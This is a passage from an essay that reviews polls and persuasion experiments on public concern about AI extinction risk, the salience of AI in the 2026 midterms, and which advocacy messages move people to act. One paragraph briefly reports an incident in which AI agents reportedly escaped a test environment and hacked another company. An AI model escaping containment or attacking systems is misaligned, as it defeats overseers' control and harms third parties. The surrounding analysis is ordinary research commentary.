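Many of the 27 per cent may also not have quite meant what they said. People can tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity without giving anything up, but to name AI as a top issue they have to leave out another. The two answers are barely linked, as we would expect if people had given the question about extinction little thought. But we would also expect this if they believed what they said and thought the danger was decades away, or that no politician could do anything about it. A pollster could separate these explanations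 by asking those who expect extinction when they expect it and whether the government could prevent it, and comparing their priorities. If those who expect it soon and think it preventable still put AI near the bottom, they probably gave the extinction question little thought.

### Why the ranking matters

Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that changes nobody's vote. In a 2003 review of research on public opinion and policy, the sociologist Paul Burstein concluded that opinion substantially influences what governments do, and that its influence is greater on issues the public considers important. By this account, the 64 per cent of Americans who think AI is developing too fast have less influence than they would if they considered the issue more important.

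The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are more pessimistic. In 2014 they compared nearly 1,800 proposed changes in American policy with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. Once they accounted for the other two groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect on policy. Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because the affluent often wanted the same things. The result is also an average over many issues, so there could be exceptions when voters care a great deal.

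Trippenbach and colleagues use such research to argue that advocates must make AI matter more to voters. Otherwise, they argue, companies and their lobbyists will decide the outcome. Groups have already formed to help elect candidates who oppose regulation. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the powerful all oppose regulation. By September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If Gilens and Page are right, this split among the powerful might do more for regulation than AI rising several points in voters' issue rankings.

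In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) recorded which issues senior congressional staff expected to matter most to voters in the midterm elections, with three choices allowed each. Ninety-three per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres. Their expectations roughly matched public opinion, and a member of Congress who relied on them would not have expected to lose many votes by ignoring AI.

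### AI in the midterms of November 2026

GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI would become a kitchen-table issue for the first time in the elections of 3 November, because of its effects on prices, jobs and political power. The prediction came partly true. According to Kauno diena's *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a Lithuanian guide to the campaign, a September poll by Emerson put the regulation of AI among the most important factors in voters' decisions, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration.

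AI did less well when people could raise any subject. The same guide describes an open-ended Pew question about what voters most wanted to hear candidates discuss. Twenty-nine per cent named the economy and 9 per cent named ethics in government, the next most common answer, so AI cannot have been named by more than 9 per cent.

In an 8–12 October survey of 1,119 adults, 35 per cent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for healthcare and 64 for the Iran war, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Gallup asked about building data centres rather than AI itself, and 30 per cent of registered voters called the issue extremely important, one point more than for climate change.

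The largest source on the election itself is the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). About half called high prices crucial, and slightly more than half said the same of government corruption. At least a third of voters therefore expected AI to do more harm than good but did not treat it as crucial. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy as the single most important issue facing the country and three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

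The figures of 6 per cent in June and 35 per cent in October can't be compared, because the questions were too different. Voters could choose only two issues in June, but could apparently choose several in October. Climate change gives some idea of how much difference this makes. In Echelon's June poll, 6 per cent of voters put the environment and climate change among their top two issues, while in October 29 per cent told Gallup that climate change was extremely important to their vote. The gap for AI is similar, so it could have arisen without any rise in AI's importance to voters between June and October.

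The gap between concern and priority has therefore not clearly narrowed, although differences between the questions could hide a change of a few points. It may have widened among liberals, whose concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026. The surest way to find out would be to ask voters The Argument's two questions again.

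## Do people change their minds when they hear the argument?

In most studies, people rate the risk from AI higher after hearing the argument than before. The average rise ranges from about 1 to 11 percentage points, and the largest rises come from studies without a control group of similar people who do not hear the argument. Nearly all these studies measure concern or risk estimates, so they provide little evidence about whether an argument could make AI a higher priority for anyone.

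### Asking people twice

The Existential Risk Observatory, Barten's organisation, ran some of the earliest tests. For a study of American and Dutch audiences, it divided 500 people into ten groups of 50 and had each group read an article or watch a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. In April 2023 the Observatory tried seven more items on 350 Americans, and the average estimate rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* produced the largest rise, and another *TIME* article, by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, tied for the smallest.

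That ranking is weak evidence about how to write persuasively, because each item had only 50 readers or viewers. If individual estimates typically moved up or down by 20 points or so, chance alone would put the best and worst of seven equally persuasive items about 7 or 8 points apart, roughly the gap the Observatory found.

The other difficulty is that people can tell what answer the researcher hopes for. Joan, the bus dispatcher, might first give an estimate of 2 per cent. She then reads an article about how AI could kill everyone, and the same person asks her again. Repeating 2 per cent might look as if she hadn't been paying attention, so she writes 5. The Observatory also asked people to list the three most likely causes of extinction, and in 2023 between about 30 and 52 per cent of each group added AI or moved it up after seeing the news item. Some had surely changed their minds, but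 all of them had just spent several minutes on an item about AI causing extinction.

Wilson relied even more on self-report. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and family, one of four short texts on AI risk, then asked whether reading it had changed their level of concern. Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned, 21 per cent "much more", and 81 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. The survey took about three minutes on average. Wilson did not measure anyone's concern beforehand, and he offered three ways to answer "more concerned" but only one to answer "less". He calls it a definitive finding that brief explanations can change people's concern, but his survey is much better evidence that people will say a text affected them.

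*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most striking result. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues and others. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

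Some of that 20-point jump in the median comes from the format of the answer sheet. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint. The median moved from the 40 to 60 per cent range to the next one up. A few people changing their answers could have caused that if nearly half the audience had already chosen a higher range. The mean rose by 6 points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times.

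The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about whether AI will kill everyone. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96 per cent agreed afterwards. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the risk at 5 per cent, but the Harvard question was more alarming because it included the assumption that nobody would do much to impede the companies. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Forty people answered the questions only beforehand, and if bored or unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave, the average underrepresents them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number.

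A newer study raises the possibility that warnings worsen people's opinion of AI in general without convincing them that humans might lose control of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made almost no difference. To check that a text could change opinions at all, the researchers also had a group of people in the United States read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterward, the 97 who passed a comprehension test had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results on whether humans might lose control of AI were too uncertain to show either a change or the absence of one. The researchers used different questions about control before and after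 the reading, which would make a small change harder to detect.

### Against a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested,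 this smaller rise could easily have been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so there is little doubt that the headlines caused the rise on the five-point scale. It is less clear what people changed their minds about. They rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. A reader who came to think AI was capable of causing a catastrophe, but no more likely to cause one, could therefore have given a higher rating.

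AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports four quick polls of about 570 Americans. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. AI Impacts included a dummy, which it introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but whose only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Eight of the ten real arguments did more to raise estimates than the dummy, but people rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven.

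Only about 45 people can have read each argument in the main poll, so neither ranking is reliable. The dummy argument still gives some reason to doubt studies like Wilson's, in which people judge how much a text has influenced them. One participant in the AI Impacts polls rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero.

In the main poll, of 500 people, the ten real arguments raised people's estimates by an average of about "1.3%" each. AI Impacts doesn't say whether this means percentage points, but it almost certainly does, because the answers were themselves percentages. The average starting estimate was 24 per cent, so a typical argument would have raised it to a little over 25.

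How people entered their answers may have affected their estimates more than anything they read. Those who used a slider changed their estimates most often, in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who clicked on a range gave substantially lower estimates from the start. AI Impacts suspects that buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1 to 5 per cent" made a low answer seem more acceptable.

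### What an average of 1.3 points can mean

An average rise of 1.3 points can come about in very different ways. Everyone's estimate might rise by 1.3 points, in which case Joan's would go from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent and she would still name housing as the country's biggest problem. Or five people in a hundred might each raise their estimate by 26 points while the other 95 keep theirs the same (0.05 × 26 = 1.3).

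An average rise of 1.3 points could mean that everyone moved by 1.3 points, or that five people in a hundred went from 10 to 36 per cent and the rest did not move. A campaigner would usually prefer the five converts, because somebody who has moved that far in an afternoon may be willing to give money, write to a representative or protest outside an office. If everyone moved slightly, there may be no new volunteers, and the campaigner has to hope that the small shifts add up. It is worth finding out who the converts are and what they have in common if only a few people moved a long way.

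The AI Impacts results could fit the pattern in which a few people change their minds a lot, with some noise added. In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent didn't change it. A bad argument that AI is dangerous might reassure a few readers, but such an argument shouldn't reassure many, so suppose the 15 per cent who lowered their estimates were just being inconsistent. Inconsistency should raise about as many estimates as it lowers, so about 15 per cent would also have gone up for that reason, and the two groups would roughly cancel out. The argument would then have persuaded the remaining 5 per cent, who would have had to move by an average of 26 points to produce the whole rise of 1.3 points. The truth was surely messier than this, but the figures don't suggest that everyone moved a little.

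At Harvard too, a minority accounted for the change, with 29 of the 89 people raising their estimates and six lowering them. For the mean to rise by 6 points, the 29 must have raised theirs by more than 20 points on average, although the wide answer ranges exaggerate this by hiding small changes within a range and enlarging those that cross into another. In the Observatory's 2023 tests, a CNN item raised the mean by 9 points, more than most items did, but had one of the smallest effects on the median. This again suggests that a few people changed their estimates a lot.

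### When people also hear the other side

AI Impacts' first, small poll listed counterarguments under each argument and got almost the opposite result from its main one. Afterwards, 21 people had lowered their estimates, 7 had raised them and 12 had left them unchanged. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would happen about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. One commenter on the post found it "embarrassing (as a human)" that the counterarguments could reverse the result, and suggested adding a reply to each one to see whether the result reversed again.

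This result would be expected if the case for existential risk were too weak to survive a challenge, but only forty people took part, and the counterarguments had the advantage of coming last. Nobody had checked that the counterarguments were as well made as the arguments they answered. In experiments on how people respond to competing descriptions of an issue, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that strong opposing messages tend to cancel each other out on all kinds of political questions.

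The Harvard event is mild evidence in the other direction, because estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections. But Soares was on stage to answer those objections, with no sceptic there to respond.

Sometimes an argument for concern includes a reason to be less concerned. In AI Impacts' polls, the least successful argument was that experts are worried, although advocates use it constantly. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of the risk of extinction that experts see. As one commenter pointed out, many people had started with a higher estimate, so the experts' figure may have given them a reason to lower theirs.

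### Newcomers move most

Of the 15 people at Harvard who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose 12 points. The average rose 10 points among people with moderate knowledge and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them, though two people are too few to show that experts in general would do the same. Estimates before the event were about the same at every level of familiarity, so a lower starting point does not explain the larger rise among newcomers.

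A similar pattern appears in research unrelated to AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives under a policy change or disaster, with a language model suggesting the next few words. In their experiment on cuts to American science funding, writing the story made participants who knew little about the issue more supportive of funding, by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). It had almost no effect on the views of those who knew more.

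If newcomers are easiest to persuade, there is some hope for advocates who think the problem is that too few people have heard the argument, since much of the public may still be in the position of those nine people. But newcomers are also the least likely to have heard the objections, and the AI Impacts result suggests that hearing them could undo some of the argument's initial effect.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. This correlation does not show whether learning about the ideas made experts more worried or whether those who were already worried sought them out. Safety researchers, who know the ideas best, presumably include many who chose the job because they were worried.

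Fewer people are also new to the argument now. Before seeing any news item, 7 per cent of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI among the likeliest causes of extinction in December 2022, and 12 per cent did in April 2023. Awareness was evidently much higher by the time of its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The same articles might well produce smaller rises today.

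### Small compared with what?

An advocate who thinks extinction is likely will be disappointed by a reader who goes from 24 to 25 per cent, but political campaigners usually change people's minds even less. Alexander Coppock and colleagues tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign on about 34,000 people, and an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved people about five times as much on a scale of the same length. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman looked at 49 field experiments with canvassing, mail and other campaign contact, and their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

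This comparison makes the headlines look more persuasive than they are, because by 2016 nearly every American had a firm opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, whereas many of the people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had probably never thought much about an AI catastrophe. The second experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, on protecting satellites from cyberattack, shows how much this matters. Their stories changed attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with an expert's account of such an attack, and by 0.67 compared with writing about something unrelated. The corresponding effects for science funding were 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller of these could have been due to chance. Part of the gap may come from a change in the questions between the two experiments, but science funding is also more polarising.

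In 2024, few people had a settled or partisan view of existential risk from AI, so it probably had more in common with satellites than with science funding. But if Republicans come to agree with Trump, who called the warnings a hoax in September 2026, arguments that worked when the public was uncommitted could have much less effect on half of it.

The stories also cast some doubt on the idea that people would act on AI if the danger felt closer. They made the two policy problems feel closer to participants' own lives by almost exactly the same amount, but opinion on policy moved a good deal for satellites and hardly at all for science funding. Making a problem feel closer was therefore not enough to change opinion on science funding, though it may be necessary in some cases.

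Some messages can be more persuasive than others even when the average effect is small. Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than half a million people in 2018 and 2020. Some were noticeably more persuasive than others, but the usual theories about what makes an advertisement work did little to predict which. If the same is true of messages about AI risk, advocates would learn more by testing many of them than by arguing about which should work.

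### How long the change lasts

All the studies of AI risk described so far took their last measurement soon after people finished reading, watching or listening, and none followed up a month later. This is a serious gap for advocates, because a belief that fades within days will not change how people vote.

Research on other subjects suggests that some of the change would survive. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read newspaper opinion pieces and found that about half of the initial effect remained after ten days, and a good part after a month. If AI risk is similar, the Observatory's first rise of nearly 7 points would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 after ten days, and AI Impacts' rise to well under 1. The effects of television advertising seem to fade faster. Alan Gerber and colleagues found that advertisements for Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas had strong effects,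 but that these had largely vanished within a week or two.

Conversations may have a longer-lasting effect. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported on canvassers who went door to door and asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. These ten-minute conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a short exchange with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory lowered people's belief in it by about a fifth, and that the drop was just as large two months later. People in these studies discussed their own experiences or their reasons for a belief, which they can't do with a headline. A conversation about superintelligence might not have as lasting an effect, because it isn't about a familiar group of people and doesn't correct a false claim.

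### Do fears of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from near-term harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and lost jobs, and that this suits the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments largely to test for this distraction, and found little evidence of it. In their first experiment, people who read the headlines about existential risk also rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points, which might have been due to chance.

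One result did favor the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk gave lower ratings to how much immediate harms would matter if they occurred, by 0.42 points out of ten. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. When they asked the same question in the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly. People in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

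The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* describes this as an example of a general rule that people who worry about one danger from AI are more likely to worry about the others. Similarly, concern about climate change persisted through the pandemic.

But people in an experiment can raise both ratings without giving anything up, while institutions have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation can spend a grant only once, and a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI may have to choose between deepfakes and superintelligence even if voters are worried about both.

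## Which messages make people want to act?

Advocates writing a leaflet have to choose whether to open with children, jobs or extinction. Three organisations have tested such messages since October 2025, and extinction came last in two of the tests. In the third, people took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously after hearing about present harms and a recent incident.

### Picking the best and the worst message

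On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages were split evenly among six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that jobs had the highest average score, children also did well, and existential risk had the lowest.

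The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens, each with four of the 18 messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw a given message about 3.3 times. MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, whereas an agreeable person asked for ratings could give every message four out of five.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose Joan, the bus dispatcher, sees a message about jobs three times, picks it as best twice and never picks it as worst. Her score for it is (2 − 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.67. She sees a message about extinction four times, picks it as best once and as worst twice, which gives (1 − 2) ÷ 4, or −0.25. The messages are then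 ranked by their average scores across all participants.

Every screen produces one best and one worst, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to roughly zero, and some must be negative even if they all make people want to act. Suppose that 10 per cent of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 30 per cent would sign after reading a message about jobs, and 28 per cent would sign after reading one about extinction. People comparing the two messages might regularly prefer the one about jobs, and extinction could rank last despite nearly tripling the number of signatures. The ranking could be the same if the jobs message raised signing to only 10.2 per cent and the extinction message had no effect.

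The Seismic test can't distinguish these two cases, because everyone in it saw messages and no one was given a petition to sign. It relied on people to judge what would move them, and the high marks for AI Impacts' dummy argument suggest they may not do this well.

The ranking also depends on how well Seismic and Blue State wrote the three sentences for each theme. One sentence, about a user whose AI therapist left them doubting what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. One weak sentence could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its tactic. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

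Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons can also kill enormous numbers of people, so the scale of the disaster was probably not the only reason messages about extinction scored low. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of an immediate personal stake.

A message about jobs can win a contest like this one and still not lead people to contact their representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

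### Anger and a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure action as well as opinion. Its director, Sam Nadel, had complained of a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and action on it. In his funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), he planned to show different groups of people different harms, then record what they intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign.

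The resulting trial, in March 2026, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults, on topics ranging from surveillance and biased algorithms to extinction by a superintelligence. The Lab had preregistered the trial, putting its plans on record in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. According to the Lab's own account in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, environmental harms increased people's willingness to act the most, job losses much less, and extinction the least. A secondhand summary of the trial gives index scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction.

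These scores do not show how the Lab built the index or how much any argument changed what people did. The top score is exactly 100, so the Lab probably scaled the others to it. If so, and if the index measures how far each argument raised willingness to act, extinction had 14 per cent of the effect of environmental harms. Environmental harms could have raised signing by 20 percentage points and extinction by 2.8, which would matter a lot to a campaign. The increases could also have been 2 points and 0.28, a gap so small that it would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

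If each person read one argument, as Nadel had planned, about 315 people read each. Roughly a quarter of people signed, so with groups that size, chance could easily put two equally good arguments 6 or 7 percentage points apart. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, according to the same summary. Signing is better evidence than a stated preference because it is an action, but the total combines all the arguments. Judging whether the arguments worked requires a comparison with people who had read none of them. The total would count as evidence against the extinction argument only if fewer people signed after reading it than after reading a different one.

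Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. That fits the ranking fairly well, because a planned data centre gives people an identifiable company and a council vote to be angry about. But the Lab randomly assigned only the arguments, so people who were already angry with technology companies may have been more likely both to report anger and to sign. Extinction could also make people angry, given how few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. A useful test would compare an extinction message that blames those leaders with one that blames nobody.

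The British and American results disagree less than they seem to. Seismic's six themes did not include the environment, so its test could not compare jobs with it. The news could also have affected either ranking. The summary of the British trial mentions a surge of anger about child safety in people's written answers during the week when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was at the centre of a scandal over sexualised images. Both tests also took place before the incidents of the summer of 2026. Extinction did badly in two countries and by two methods, which is harder to attribute to chance or the news. But that may be due more to how the messages described extinction than to the subject itself.

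*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study that compared stories about harm from AI, most of them taken from news reports. The most compelling was one the researchers had made up, about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So an imaginary future harm can be more compelling than real present ones if the reader has somebody to picture. But an advocate who wants to convey that everyone could die may find that a story about one victim, though vivid, makes the danger seem much too small.

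### Present harms first, then catastrophe

The American research firm Engagious tested whether people would accept a warning about catastrophe if something more familiar came first. In late July and August 2026 it ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in separate groups.

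The most successful script had four steps. It began with current problems, such as job losses, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. Next, it described the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. It then turned to future dangers: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans on its own. It ended with government action, including federal safety tests, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips. This worked with both conservative and liberal men and women, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

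The third step had failed in the first round, when it relied on warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced their warnings with the Hugging Face story, which most participants had never heard. Many were horrified and no longer saw talk of future dangers as fearmongering.

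Engagious had expected to need the current problems as an introduction, but not a real example as well. The example probably helped, but it was not the only change. The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves. Another revision replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber", which people who used AI did not think was true of them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious does not report scores or the number of participants, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

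It is also unclear whether the order mattered. An experiment could test this by having some people hear about Hugging Face and future catastrophe without first hearing about jobs and children. If they reacted just as strongly, advocates could leave that opening out. Participants also did not believe the rival script's promises of miraculous progress in health, food and the economy, so a better-written case for AI might have done more to weaken the pro-safety script's effect.

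In the first round, participants supported six government policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so the warning about catastrophe may not be needed to win their support. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. People who approve of a policy but expect it to fail have little reason to campaign for it. Dial tests aren't designed to detect this, because they only record people's reactions during a script.

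### Does changing minds lead to action?

Advocates who rely on studies of concern and risk estimates assume that the message that changes the most minds will also get the most people to act. Some of the best evidence on this comes from two large experiments on whether AI can persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults chatted with an AI model, usually for about seven minutes. Most of them talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign a particular petition. The rest, a control group, discussed an unrelated topic, such as fluoride or recycling.

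The petitions were real, and a signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address. In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In the second, in March 2026, they were 19.7 points more likely.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that most increased support for a petition also produced the most signatures, as they should if changing minds is the way to get people to sign. In the first experiment, which tested 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

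With only fifteen combinations and eight strategies to compare, both experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. These figures also compare conversations rather than people, so a person who changes their mind may still be more likely to sign than one who doesn't. But the results for factual information also suggest that more persuasive conversations don't produce more signatures. In the first experiment, conversations full of facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive conversations, but did not produce more signatures. In the second, facts about the issue were the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting people to sign.

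The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. This seems to be part of the explanation. Joan, who already thinks superintelligence could kill everybody, belongs in the second group. An advocate may get less from her by spending seven minutes raising her estimate from 2 to 4 per cent than by simply asking her to sign.

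If a measured change of opinion is a poor guide to which conversations produce signatures, tests that rely on people's guesses about which AI message would move them may be no better. The choice of message may also matter less for action than a ranking suggests. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The best was a mixture of all the others. Next came one that helped people plan when, where and how they would act, and then one that led them through a series of small commitments. Both did better than a strategy built on empathy and moral outrage, which is some reason to doubt that anger is the best way to get people to act.

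None of the petitions concerned extinction from AI. But one of the eight in the first experiment called for action to stop the risk of nuclear war, and the effect on signing was fairly consistent across all eight. So people will sign a petition about mass death if they are given a reason and a chance to. However, nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, and people who would sign a petition against them might still hesitate over a danger that has no precedent.

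The participants were also paid for their attention, unlike people scrolling past an advertisement. Signing a petition takes little effort, so a seven-minute chat that persuades someone to sign may not persuade them to write to their representative, let alone change their vote.

### Whether to lead with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their test that advocates should start with harms people already recognise and build from there. They expect appeals about extinction to fail as the basis for a popular movement, for psychological reasons that they admit nobody has tested directly on AI. They also cite as evidence Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are only a rough measure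 of interest and don't show how long it lasts.

Starting with near-term harms helps with existential risk only if the resulting policies also apply to the most dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues think such policies could. A law written in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against a system that might escape human control. Their model is environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause with lasting institutions.

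Critics reply that such a campaign may succeed without reducing the largest risk. A parent who fears chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. A town that defeats a data centre may not care if the company builds it two counties away. Someone who has lost a job to AI may want retraining or compensation, neither of which would stop a company from developing superintelligence. Politicians could then say they had dealt with AI, and the campaign would have used up its best chance of getting their attention.

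Trippenbach and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that campaigns could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which calm the public without giving regulators any new powers, and that companies could fight back by calling the campaigns a moral panic. They say advocates must deliberately connect each harm to broader reform. This is sensible advice, but people who joined a campaign to protect children need not support its leaders on other issues.

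Protests have had some narrow successes. Waging Nonviolence (2025) recalls that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon project to use AI in drone warfare, after employees protested against the company's involvement. But it describes this and other acts of resistance to AI as "disparate and localized", and no general movement to restrain AI followed the Google protest.

Some campaigners once hoped that people who joined for other reasons would later come to worry about extinction, much as some people give up meat for the sake of the environment and then begin to care about animals. At least one of these campaigners has since abandoned this view. The comparison may be too hopeful, because someone who gives up meat for any reason has already done something animal campaigners want, while someone who opposes a data centre because of its noise has not necessarily done anything that a campaigner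 against superintelligence would ask for.

Much of the disagreement depends on how drastic a policy the risk requires. If testing, audits and incident reports would be enough, advocates may not need to persuade the public about extinction, since Engagious found support for such measures even among people who did not worry about catastrophe. An international ban on superintelligence is harder to justify by pointing to lost jobs or lonely teenagers. People would have to give up benefits they might want, possibly for decades, and would presumably keep supporting the ban only if they believed in the danger.

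Messages about near-term harms also carry political risks. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, argue that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Several near-term themes are already part of party politics. Environmental harm topped the British index, but an American campaign that led with it might sound like a Democratic one, because the parties disagree so much about climate change. Child safety is less likely to seem partisan, since Trippenbach and colleagues describe it as a concern of both parties.

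Some groups are already trying to combine the approaches. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, titled one campaign *AI not just coming for your job*. It starts with the familiar fear of losing work, then cites scientists who warn of human extinction. It still demands a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The critics' objection has much less force against a campaign like this, because it changes how the message opens but keeps the demand.

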